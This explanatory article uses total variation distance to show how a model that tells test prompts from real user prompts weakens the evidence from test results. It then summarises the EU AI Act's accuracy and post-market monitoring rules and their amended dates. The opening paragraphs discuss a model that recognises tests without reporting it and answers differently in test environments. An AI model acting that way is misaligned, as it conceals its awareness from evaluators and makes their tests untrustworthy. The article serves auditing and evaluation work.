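For a language model, the source distribution may be a set of test prompts and the target distribution the prompts of real users. A model that can tell the two apart is a domain classifier. If it labels 80% of test prompts and 10% of real prompts as tests, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, apart from sampling error. The 80% detection rate alone doesn't give a lower bound, because a model that labelled every prompt a test would detect all of the tests.

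A low score wouldn't show that test prompts and real prompts are alike, since the model might recognise tests without reporting it when asked. A high score means that good test results are weak evidence about real use, unless there is some other reason to expect the model to behave the same way in both. With a distance of 0.70, a model with an error of 0.02 on the tests could have an error of 0.72 on real prompts.

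Labelling a random sample of real conversations avoids this problem, because the sample comes from the target distribution. The auditor should label the answers the model originally gave users, because if the same prompts are sent again in a test environment, the model might detect the environment and answer differently.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements, including one on accuracy, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. A recital in the text from the Council of the EU mentions delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers comply.

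Article 72 of the Act covers monitoring after a system is on the market, which the European Commission's *Article 72* page summarises as a duty to actively collect and analyse data. According to the wording reprinted in RGPD's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, the data must cover performance throughout a system's lifetime and allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

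These provisions don't mention distances between distributions, or set a confidence level or a number of labelled cases. A provider could include a distance in its monitoring as an early warning, but a distance alone would be little evidence that the system was still accurate.
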